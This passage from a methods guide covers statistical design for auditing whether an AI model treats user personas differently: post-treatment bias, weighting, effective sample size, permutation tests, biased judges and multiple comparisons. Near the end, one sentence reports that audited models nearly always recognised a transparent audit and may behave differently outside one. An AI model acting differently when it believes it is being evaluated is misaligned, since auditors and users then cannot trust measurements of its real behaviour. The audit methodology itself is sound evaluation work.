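Even if both personas reach the state equally often, the users who reach it may differ. *Priming bias versus post-treatment bias in experimental designs* (2023) shows that the effect within a subgroup can remain unknown even if the treatment doesn't change the subgroup's size. For example, suppose half of each persona's users are talkative and half are reserved, and the assistant learns the income of A's talkative users and B's reserved ones. The disclosure rate would be 50% for both personas, but the auditor would be comparing different kinds of people.

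### Remedies from audit experiments

*Avoiding Post-Treatment Bias in Audit Experiments* (Coppock, 2018) discusses an audit that closely resembles the income example. Researchers emailed American election officials under Latino and non-Latino white names to ask what voters needed. Officials answered 64.8% of the emails from Latino names and 70.5% of the others. The researchers also compared how friendly the answers were, but they could measure friendliness only for officials who answered, and the name had affected who answered. Coppock sorts officials into four types: those who would answer either name, only the Latino name, only the white name, or neither. The name has a well-defined effect on friendliness only for officials who would answer either one, and nobody can tell which officials these are.

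One remedy is to calculate the highest and lowest effects that the data allow for that group. For the emails, this gave a nearly useless range of −66 to +65 percentage points, but the range is narrower in the income example. Half of all users would disclose their income to the assistant under either cue, and they average 9 with B. With A, they might be the half that scored 9 or the half that scored 7, so the effect of A's cue on them is between −2 and 0. The true effect is 0, because they score 9 with either cue.

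Coppock's other suggestion is to redefine the outcome so that every case has one. If an official never replied, for example, that counts as not friendly. Latino names then received friendly answers 6.1 percentage points less often, rather than the 3.5 points found in the faulty comparison. An auditor could similarly count a conversation as a success only if the assistant learned the income and used it. If the assistant always uses the income when it knows it, the success rate is 100% for A and 50% for B.

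An auditor who simulates users can fix this problem in a way Coppock's researchers couldn't, by writing persona cards that specify which users volunteer their income. That trait is set before the conversation begins, so it is safe to compare A's volunteers with B's volunteers, and A's reserved users with B's. The gap is 0 among volunteers and 3 among reserved users.

### Finding where conversations split

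Matched states are more useful as results than as a filter for choosing which conversations to compare. Persona A disclosed the income in 100% of conversations and persona B in 50%. This difference is a valid estimate of the persona's effect on disclosure because it includes every conversation. The gap in facts obtained that Deng and colleagues reported for PersonaChatBench is a valid estimate for the same reason.

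An auditor can tabulate the share of conversations in each state at each turn, and look for the first turn at which the shares differ more between personas than between repeated runs with one persona. Lack of overlap is informative in this comparison, because a state that only the warehouse worker reaches, such as a long discussion of month-to-month tenancy, shows where the assistant led that persona.

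An auditor can also use the table to choose which states to replay. In the income example, an auditor with access to the assistant could swap the cue in histories where income has been disclosed. The scores wouldn't change, which would show that the matching produced B's apparent advantage. A second replay, starting just before the assistant asks about income, would show that it asks A but not B. The auditor should run these replays on new conversations, because the largest gap among many states is usually partly due to chance.

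### Weighting for the chance of reaching a state

If a replay is impossible, the auditor can try to correct the mix of users in a state. Each conversation that reached the state gets the weight

weight = 1 / P(reaching the state, given the cue and the earlier history)

so that conversations that were unlikely to get there also stand for similar ones that didn't.

Suppose the assistant asks B's reserved users about their income 20% of the time. Of 100 conversations with B, 50 users volunteer their income and score 9, 10 disclose it when asked and score 7, and 40 never disclose it and score 4. The 60 conversations in which the user disclosed their income average 8.67, which is still above A's 8.0. But each of the 10 reserved users had only a 20% chance of being asked, so each gets a weight of 5. The weighted average is (50 × 9 + 10 × 5 × 7) / (50 + 50) = 8.0, the same as for A. The assistant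 therefore serves both personas equally well once it knows their income, and the overall gap of 1.2 points (8.0 − 6.8) comes from how often it asks.

*Adjusting for Unmeasured Confounding in Marginal Structural Models with Propensity-Score Fixed Effects* (2021) credits the general method to Robins, who developed it for treatments that continue over time. The weight is based on the probability of the whole sequence of treatments, given what came before each one. In an audit, a conversation that took branches with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.4 at two forks would get a weight of 1 / (0.5 × 0.4) = 5.

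The method depends on four assumptions. One is that the recorded features include everything that affects both the chance of reaching the state and the score there. In a basic simulation, this holds for the assistant's replies if the features include the full history and the cue, but it can fail once a summary replaces the history. For example, if the assistant asks more questions of users who write clearly, and also advises them better, weights that ignore clarity will not remove the bias. In their study of arrests and charges, Gaebler and colleagues call the corresponding condition subset ignorability. It requires that, among arrested people who are alike on the recorded features, perceived race is unrelated to how the prosecutor would decide their cases.

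Every kind of user must also have some chance of reaching the state with either cue. In the original example, B's reserved users had no chance of doing so with one of the cues, so weighting can't represent them. A very small chance is almost as bad. If the assistant asked reserved users for their income 1% of the time, an audit with 100 volunteers and 100 reserved users would have, on average, one reserved user who disclosed an income, and that conversation would count as much as those of all 100 volunteers. *Investigating the causal effects of multiple treatments using longitudinal data* (2024) warns that such extreme weights make estimates unstable.

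The probabilities have to be right as well. Researchers usually estimate them with a statistical model, and *Residual Balancing* (2018) states that the standard guarantee requires correct models of both the treatment and the outcome. If the auditor estimated the chance of a question at 40% instead of 20%, the weight would be 2.5 and B's average would be 8.33, a false advantage of a third of a point.

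Finally, the state has to mean the same thing however a conversation reached it. Fresh and Shin give the example of a chatbot that tells someone it understands their concern about democratic institutions, which sounds sincere after a respectful exchange but patronising after a string of dismissive replies. The state "income disclosed" can likewise cover both a user who gave an exact figure at the start and one who gave a rough figure after three requests. If the assistant can do more with the exact figure, the auditor has to treat these as two states and match them separately, which leaves fewer conversations in each.

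## Statistical design and analysis

Each of these designs produces a set of scores and a difference between two averages. To judge whether chance could have produced the difference, an auditor has to know how many independent observations it is based on, which is usually far fewer than the number of replies.

### Turns, conversations and scenarios

Consecutive replies tend to resemble each other because the assistant writes each one from almost the same conversation history. If it is explaining month-to-month tenancy in turn two, it will probably still be doing so in turn three. Statisticians call this resemblance autocorrelation. If auditors treat the scores of all the replies as independent, they count much of the same information several times.

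Schessl (2026), in *The Autocorrelation Blind Spot*, measured the effect of ignoring the dependence between turns in a conversation. The data were 202 conversations between German speakers and four chatbots, with 11,639 pairs of user messages and replies. The study tested whether labels for manipulative replies were associated with 66 automatic measures, such as how far the meaning shifts from one turn to the next. A test that treated all the pairs as independent found 81 significant associations, but 34 of them (42%) were no longer significant after the analysis corrected for this dependence.

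Only five people produced these conversations, and Schessl warns that other collections and measures may give a higher or lower figure than 42%. The share of findings lost also varied by type of measure, from none to all, though these extremes rest on one to three findings each. An auditor therefore can't tell how much pooling turns has distorted a result without making the correction.

One part of the correction replaces the number of turns, n, with a smaller effective number. If ρ is the correlation between a measure's values in consecutive turns, then

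effective number = n × (1 − ρ) / (1 + ρ)

With 200 turns and ρ = 0.8, the effective sample size is 200 × 0.2 / 1.8, or about 22. In Schessl's worked example, a correlation of 0.15 between a measure and a label has a p-value of 0.034 with 200 observations and 0.51 with 22. The formula can overcorrect when the label changes from turn to turn, because the reduction in effective sample size also depends on how long the label persists. A persona stays the same throughout a conversation, so the full reduction applies.

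In a persona audit, the auditor should give each conversation one score and treat the conversation as the unit of analysis. The auditor assigns the persona once per conversation, and the assistant's first question can set the direction of every later turn. Even a conversation of 200 turns therefore shows only one of the ways it could have gone.

Conversations about the same problem aren't fully independent either. Ten conversations about the withheld deposit share the same facts, the same law and the assistant's knowledge of deposits. A scenario is a problem together with its facts and opening request. Grouping conversations by scenario can increase the standard error of an average, which is roughly how far the average is likely to be from the value that unlimited data would give. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) reports a similar effect on a reading test with several questions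 about each passage, where the standard error was three times as large once the calculation allowed for the shared passages.

### More scenarios or more runs?

Suppose an auditor writes S scenarios and runs each one R times with each persona. For each scenario, they subtract the warehouse worker's average score from the teacher's, then average these gaps over all scenarios. A hard scenario lowers both personas' scores, so the subtraction removes differences in difficulty. According to *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025), this kind of pairing can reveal differences several times smaller.

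Write t for the standard deviation of the true gap between scenarios, and s for the standard deviation between runs of one persona in one scenario. Then

variance of the mean gap = t²/S + 2s²/(SR)

and the standard error is its square root. This is Miller's formula for comparing two models, applied to two personas. The table shows three ways to spend 500 conversations when s is 1.5 points.

| Design | Standard error if t = 0.5 | Standard error if t = 2 |
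|---|---|---|
| 50 scenarios, 5 runs per persona | 0.152 | 0.313 |
| 125 scenarios, 2 runs per persona | 0.141 | 0.224 |
| 250 scenarios, 1 run per persona | 0.138 | 0.184 |

The second term of the formula is 0.018 in every row because it depends only on the total number of conversations. The first term shrinks only when the auditor adds scenarios. For the same number of conversations, using more scenarios therefore always gives an estimate that is at least as precise, but the advantage is small unless the gap varies a lot between scenarios.

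The formula also gives the audit size needed. To detect a gap 80% of the time with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the standard error must be at most the gap divided by 2.8. With t = 0.5, detecting a gap of 0.3 points would take 415 scenarios with one run per persona (830 conversations), or 101 scenarios with five runs per persona (1,010 conversations).

Writing a scenario takes longer than generating a run, so an auditor may have only 50 scenarios. Going from one run per persona to five would then reduce the standard error from 0.308 to 0.152, and 20 runs would reduce it to 0.097. More runs can't reduce it below 0.071, because the 50 scenarios are only a sample of the problems that tenants have. If the auditor draws conclusions only about those 50, that sampling error no longer counts, and five runs give a standard error of 0.134.

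Setting the temperature to zero removes s, the variation between repeated answers to the same question, but it can increase t, the variation between questions. Miller gives the example of a true-or-false test on which a model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions. At temperature zero, every chance above one half becomes 1 and every chance below it becomes 0. The variance between questions triples, from 1/12 to 1/4, so the total variance is the same as before, and repeating the questions can no longer reduce it.

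### Why one run per persona hides too much

With one run per persona, each scenario gives a single difference with a variance of t² + 2s². In the example this is 0.25 + 4.5 = 4.75. But t = 1.5 and s = 1.12 would also give about 4.75, and the auditor can't tell from the data which case applies. The standard error of the average gap is still correct, since the observed differences reflect variation both between scenarios and between runs. But the auditor can't determine whether a five-point gap in the deposit scenario is a real weakness or the result of one unlucky conversation.

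*AgentLens* (2026), an evaluation of coding assistants, shows that a single run can miss substantial variation. Five identical runs of one model gave very similar overall scores, with a standard deviation of 0.94 on a 100-point scale, but 16 of the 32 combinations of scenario and persona passed in some runs and failed in others.

With at least two runs, the auditor can estimate s from the differences between runs of the same persona, which are the same-persona control, and subtract its contribution:

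t² = variance of the observed gaps − 2s²/R

In the design with 50 scenarios and five runs, the observed gaps would have a variance of about 1.15, of which 0.9 is due to chance and 0.25 to real differences between scenarios. The estimate of 0.25 has a standard error of about 0.24, so the audit could measure the average gap well and still be unable to show that the gap varies between scenarios. If an auditor is not especially interested in particular scenarios, two runs per persona are a good default, because the control then reduces precision very little.

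### Permutation tests and the bootstrap

A permutation test shows what gaps chance alone would produce. With five runs per persona, it works as follows.

1. Within each scenario, shuffle the persona labels among the ten conversations and leave the scores where they are.
2. Calculate the average gap again.
3. Repeat this several thousand times.
4. Count how often the shuffled gap is at least as far from zero as the real one. That share is the p-value.

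Shuffling persona labels within each scenario preserves the differences in difficulty between scenarios. If the two personas shared seeds, the auditor should swap labels only between runs with the same seed. With one run per persona in each scenario, a swap reverses the sign of that scenario's gap. Five scenarios then cannot give a two-sided p-value below 0.05, because even if the teacher scores higher in all five, 2 of the 32 possible arrangements are equally extreme (p = 0.0625).

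This procedure tests whether the persona makes a difference in any scenario, which is easy to confuse with whether it makes a difference on average. Suppose the average gap over all possible scenarios is zero, but the persona helps in some and hurts in others, with t = 2. An auditor with 50 scenarios and five runs per persona would get a p-value below 0.05 about 30% of the time, compared with about 8% if t = 0.5. To test the average gap, the auditor should swap the labels of all ten conversations in a scenario together, so that the comparison includes the variation between scenarios.

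To compute a bootstrap confidence interval, the auditor draws 50 scenarios at random with replacement from the original 50, keeps all the conversations in each, and calculates the average gap. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of these averages form the interval. Resampling individual conversations within scenarios would leave out t and make the interval too narrow. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, resamples whole groups for this reason, and *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) keeps all paraphrases of a question together. Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary for a plain average over many scenarios, since the standard deviation of the gaps divided by √S gives the same standard error.

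### Simulators, judges and other sources of variation

Scenarios and runs aren't the only things that could have been different. Another auditor might have described the personas in other words, or used another simulator or judge. A mixed model estimates these sources of variation together:

score = average + persona + scenario + persona × scenario + wording + simulator + judge + run

The model treats the persona's effect as one fixed quantity and the other terms as draws from larger populations, each with its own spread. The persona × scenario term lets the gap between personas differ from one scenario to another, as t does in the formula. If simulators or judges might also affect the gap, the model needs similar terms for them.

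*EVA-Bench* (2026) fitted models of this type to the scores of voice assistants. In all 22 combinations of subject area and measure, which assistant did better depended on the scenario, and this dependence accounted for 4 to 18% of the total variance. Gaps between personas may well depend on the scenario too, though the benchmark compares assistants, not users.

Ignoring the other sources of error can make a result look much more certain than it is. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, examined error from the choice of judge model and the phrasing of its instructions. In applications to safety and political ideology, standard errors that ignored such choices were 53 to 70% smaller than corrected ones. More data made the problem worse, because extra conversations narrow the confidence interval without removing the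 error that comes from relying on one judge. Messing recommends a small pilot to find out which source is worth sampling more.

A mixed model can't estimate the spread across simulators from only one or two of them, so an auditor with two simulators should report the gap for each separately. If the two gaps have opposite signs, their average would be misleading.

### Why one name can't represent a group

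If every warehouse worker in an audit has the same name and introductory sentence, the effect of the group can't be separated from the effect of that wording, however many conversations are run. If the average score for the same group varies between wordings with standard deviation w, and each group has W wordings used equally often, this variation adds 2w²/W to the variance of the gap between two groups' average scores.

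Suppose w is 0.4 points, and the auditor uses 50 scenarios and five runs with t = 0.5. If the auditor is comparing only two particular wordings, the standard error of the gap is 0.152, so a gap of 0.6 is almost four standard errors from zero. If the auditor is using those wordings to compare the groups, the standard error is 0.586, and the same gap is only about one standard error from zero. Using ten wordings per group reduces the standard error for the group comparison to 0.235, even if the number of conversations stays the same.

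For *The Voice Behind the Words*, Bokkahalli Satish, Minixhofer and colleagues (2026) collected 2,880 replies from three assistants that take speech as input, using cloned voices with six accents. On a five-point scale, replies to women with Eastern European accents averaged 3.15 for helpfulness, compared with 3.62 for women with Southern British accents. But the study cloned only one man and one woman per accent, so the replies respond to just 12 voices, and each of these two averages covers replies to a single woman's voice. The researchers acknowledge that they can't fully separate the effects of accent and gender from those of the individual speaker or flaws in the synthetic speech.

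Spreading a fixed number of responses over more conditions usually has little downside. *BiAxisBias* (2026) compared ways to choose 200 responses for an audit of bias. On average, a concentrated sample differed from the score for the full set of responses by 10.63 percentage points, a sample stratified across conditions by 1.75, and a simple random sample by 1.86. An auditor can get a similar spread by randomly assigning names and wordings to scenarios instead of repeating one pair hundreds of times.

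### Conversations of unequal length

The persona can affect how long a conversation lasts, and pooling all replies gives longer conversations more weight. If one conversation has eight replies that average 8 points and another has two that average 4, the average per reply is 7.2 and the average per conversation is 6. If users leave after poor replies, pooling makes the service look better than most users would find it.

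Dropping short conversations would introduce the post-treatment bias described earlier. If poor replies make one persona leave early more often, the remaining conversations overstate how well the assistant serves that persona. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) addresses a similar problem in measuring how much AI agents vary between runs. Keeping only the runs that met a minimum requirement selects them by their outcome, so the paper reports results both with and without the runs that didn't meet it.

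The safest outcome is one that can be measured for every conversation, such as the quality of the advice the user had when the conversation ended. To compare personas at a fixed turn, the auditor can carry forward the last advice given to users who left earlier. Criteria that count as met if any reply in the conversation satisfies them need more caution, because longer conversations have more chances to meet them, as in PersonaChatBench's finance tasks.

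Missing scores can hide the effect of an early exit. Deng and colleagues also measured whether assistants met needs that the simulated user had expressed, such as a request for plain language. They excluded unexpressed needs and gave no score to conversations with no scored needs. This is fair to the assistant, which has no information about unexpressed preferences. In an audit, however, vague replies could lead one persona to leave before expressing any needs, and the average would exclude those conversations. For each persona, the auditor should report the shares of conversations that received a score, that ended early, and that reached the turn limit.

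### A judge that can see the cue

A judge model that is told who the user is may be biased by that information, and its bias would look like the assistant's. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) gave six judge models pairs of texts with labels describing the supposed authors, then swapped the labels without changing the texts. On creative writing, Qwen3-235B chose the first text 74 percentage points more often when its author was labelled "educated" and the other author "uneducated" than when the labels were reversed. Age labels shifted choices by up to 29 points. Gender and ethnicity labels shifted them by at most 8 points, in no consistent direction.

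The judges' explanations rarely mentioned the labels, and those for creative writing never mentioned the author's age, so reading the explanations is a poor way to check for bias. The judges were older models, and the labels described authors rather than users. But the education label is close enough to the contrast between a retired schoolteacher and a warehouse worker to be a concern.

Blinding the judge to the persona is simple if the cue is only in the voice or in stored information about the user. In the accent study, the judge saw the text of the question and the reply but nothing about the speaker. In a free-running conversation, the user's messages reveal the persona, so the auditor can show the judge only the final advice and the facts of the case, with any mention of identity removed, and ask specific questions, such as whether the advice points out the missed deadline. Some outcomes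 depend on the user, such as whether an explanation suits a novice. For these, the judge needs to know what the user understands, but not the user's job or origin.

An auditor can also measure the judge's bias by having it score identical transcripts under both persona labels. If the judge scores the same advice 0.3 points lower when the user is labelled a warehouse worker, its bias may account for 0.3 points of a 0.5-point gap between the personas. A judge that compares two replies side by side should see them in both orders. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) found that models choosing between applicants favoured the first one listed, and that this effect was as large as any demographic effect in the study.

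A blind judge can still miss real differences. In the accent study, when the judge rated the helpfulness of each reply separately, accent had no significant effect (p = 0.33). But when 18 people chose the most and least helpful of four replies, they ranked replies to Eastern European and Chinese accents significantly lower than replies to American ones. Bokkahalli Satish and colleagues conclude that people are more sensitive to these differences. Sample size may also help explain the different results, since they analysed 420 rankings from people and only 238 from the judge on a similar task.

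### Many outcomes at once

A persona audit can easily measure 20 outcomes, from the tone of a reply to the number of questions asked. If the persona affects none of them and the outcomes are independent, the chance that at least one has a p-value below 0.05 is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. The best protection against such false positives is to choose one main outcome before collecting data. For the rest, the auditor can use a common correction for multiple comparisons.

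Holm's method limits the risk of even one false finding. It compares the smallest of m p-values with 0.05/m, the next with 0.05/(m − 1) and so on, accepting findings until a p-value exceeds its threshold. The Benjamini–Hochberg method limits the expected share of false findings among those reported. It finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest p-value is at most 0.05 × k/m, and accepts the findings with the k smallest p-values. With p-values of 0.004, 0.012, 0.020, 0.035 and 0.30, Holm's method accepts two findings and Benjamini–Hochberg accepts four. Holm's method suits a public accusation of discrimination, while Benjamini–Hochberg is suitable when searching for problems that the auditor will test again on new conversations.

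Either correction has to cover every comparison the auditor ran, including those for subgroups and discarded outcomes. *evalci* enforces this by running all pairwise comparisons before it displays any. Vohra and Ravikiran chose their main test in advance, then sent 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage to five models, changing only the applicant's name. None of their 36 planned contrasts was significant after correction.

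### Showing that a gap is small enough to ignore

A non-significant gap may mean that the assistant treats both personas alike, or that the audit was too small to detect a difference. Before claiming that a gap is negligible, the auditor has to decide how large a gap would matter. In the tenant example, advice given without knowing about the photographs scores four points lower, so an average gap of 0.2 points would correspond to one extra user in 20 whose photographs the assistant never learns about. The auditor might choose 0.2 points as the limit.

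An equivalence test then checks whether the whole 90% confidence interval lies between −0.2 and +0.2. The level is usually 90% because the test combines two one-sided tests, each with a 5% risk of error. With a standard error of 0.152, the interval extends 0.25 points on either side of the observed gap, so even a gap of zero would fail. If the true gap is zero and t = 0.5, the auditor needs about 1,020 scenarios with one run per persona to have an 80% chance of passing. Auditors may want to raise the 0.2 limit when they see how many scenarios they need, so they should set it before they see any results.

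The audit also has to show that it could have found a gap. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes two checks that are easy to adapt. A null test compares two samples with no true difference, such as two sets of runs with the teacher, and should find a significant gap about 5% of the time. A positive control introduces a known difference. For example, the auditor could remove the missed deadline from a tenth of the warehouse worker's advice and see whether the measured gap grows by the right amount. Vohra and Ravikiran planted disparities of this kind, and their measurements tracked the disparities' sizes.

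Even with such checks, their null result may not hold for real applicants, because the models nearly always recognised the purpose of an audit when it was transparent and may behave differently outside one. An average gap near zero can also combine gaps in opposite directions. If the average is zero and t, the standard deviation of the gap across scenarios, is 0.5, one persona or the other is ahead by more than half a point in about a third of scenarios.

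### A reporting template

A report is easier to check if each claim is listed with the effect it estimates, its design and the same-persona control. The table gives an example for the deposit scenario. It uses the invented averages from earlier sections and assumes 300 runs for each combination of cue and policy, and 300 first replies for each cue. All gaps favour the teacher.

| Claim | Effect estimated | Design | Same-persona control | Gap (95% interval) |
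|---|---|---|---|---|
| The warehouse worker persona gets worse advice than the teacher | Total effect of the persona | Free-running conversations, each with its own cue and policy | Standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs | 2.0 points (1.8 to 2.2) |
| The cue alone leads to worse advice for a forthcoming user | Total effect of the cue | Free-running conversations, teacher's policy, two cues | As above | 0.5 points (0.3 to 0.7) |
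| The cue alone leads to worse advice for a terse user | Total effect of the cue | Free-running conversations, warehouse worker's policy, two cues | As above | 1.0 points (0.8 to 1.2) |
| The assistant is less likely to ask about the photographs first | Fixed-history effect | Same request, cue swapped, first reply only | First question differs in 42% of pairs of teacher runs and 50% of pairs of warehouse worker runs | 20 percentage points (12 to 28) |

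Below the table, the auditor should list what all the rows share. Here the list would include one scenario, one wording per cue, one simulator, a judge that saw only the final advice, and four planned tests, all significant after Holm's correction. It should also give the assistant's version and temperature, the dates of the runs, the stopping rule, and the proportion of each persona's conversations that ended early.

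The intervals are narrow because they cover only variation between runs, so they support claims only about this deposit problem and these two introductions. The broader claim that the assistant gives immigrants worse legal advice would need a separate test with many legal problems, several wordings per group, and personas that differ in immigration status but not in occupation.
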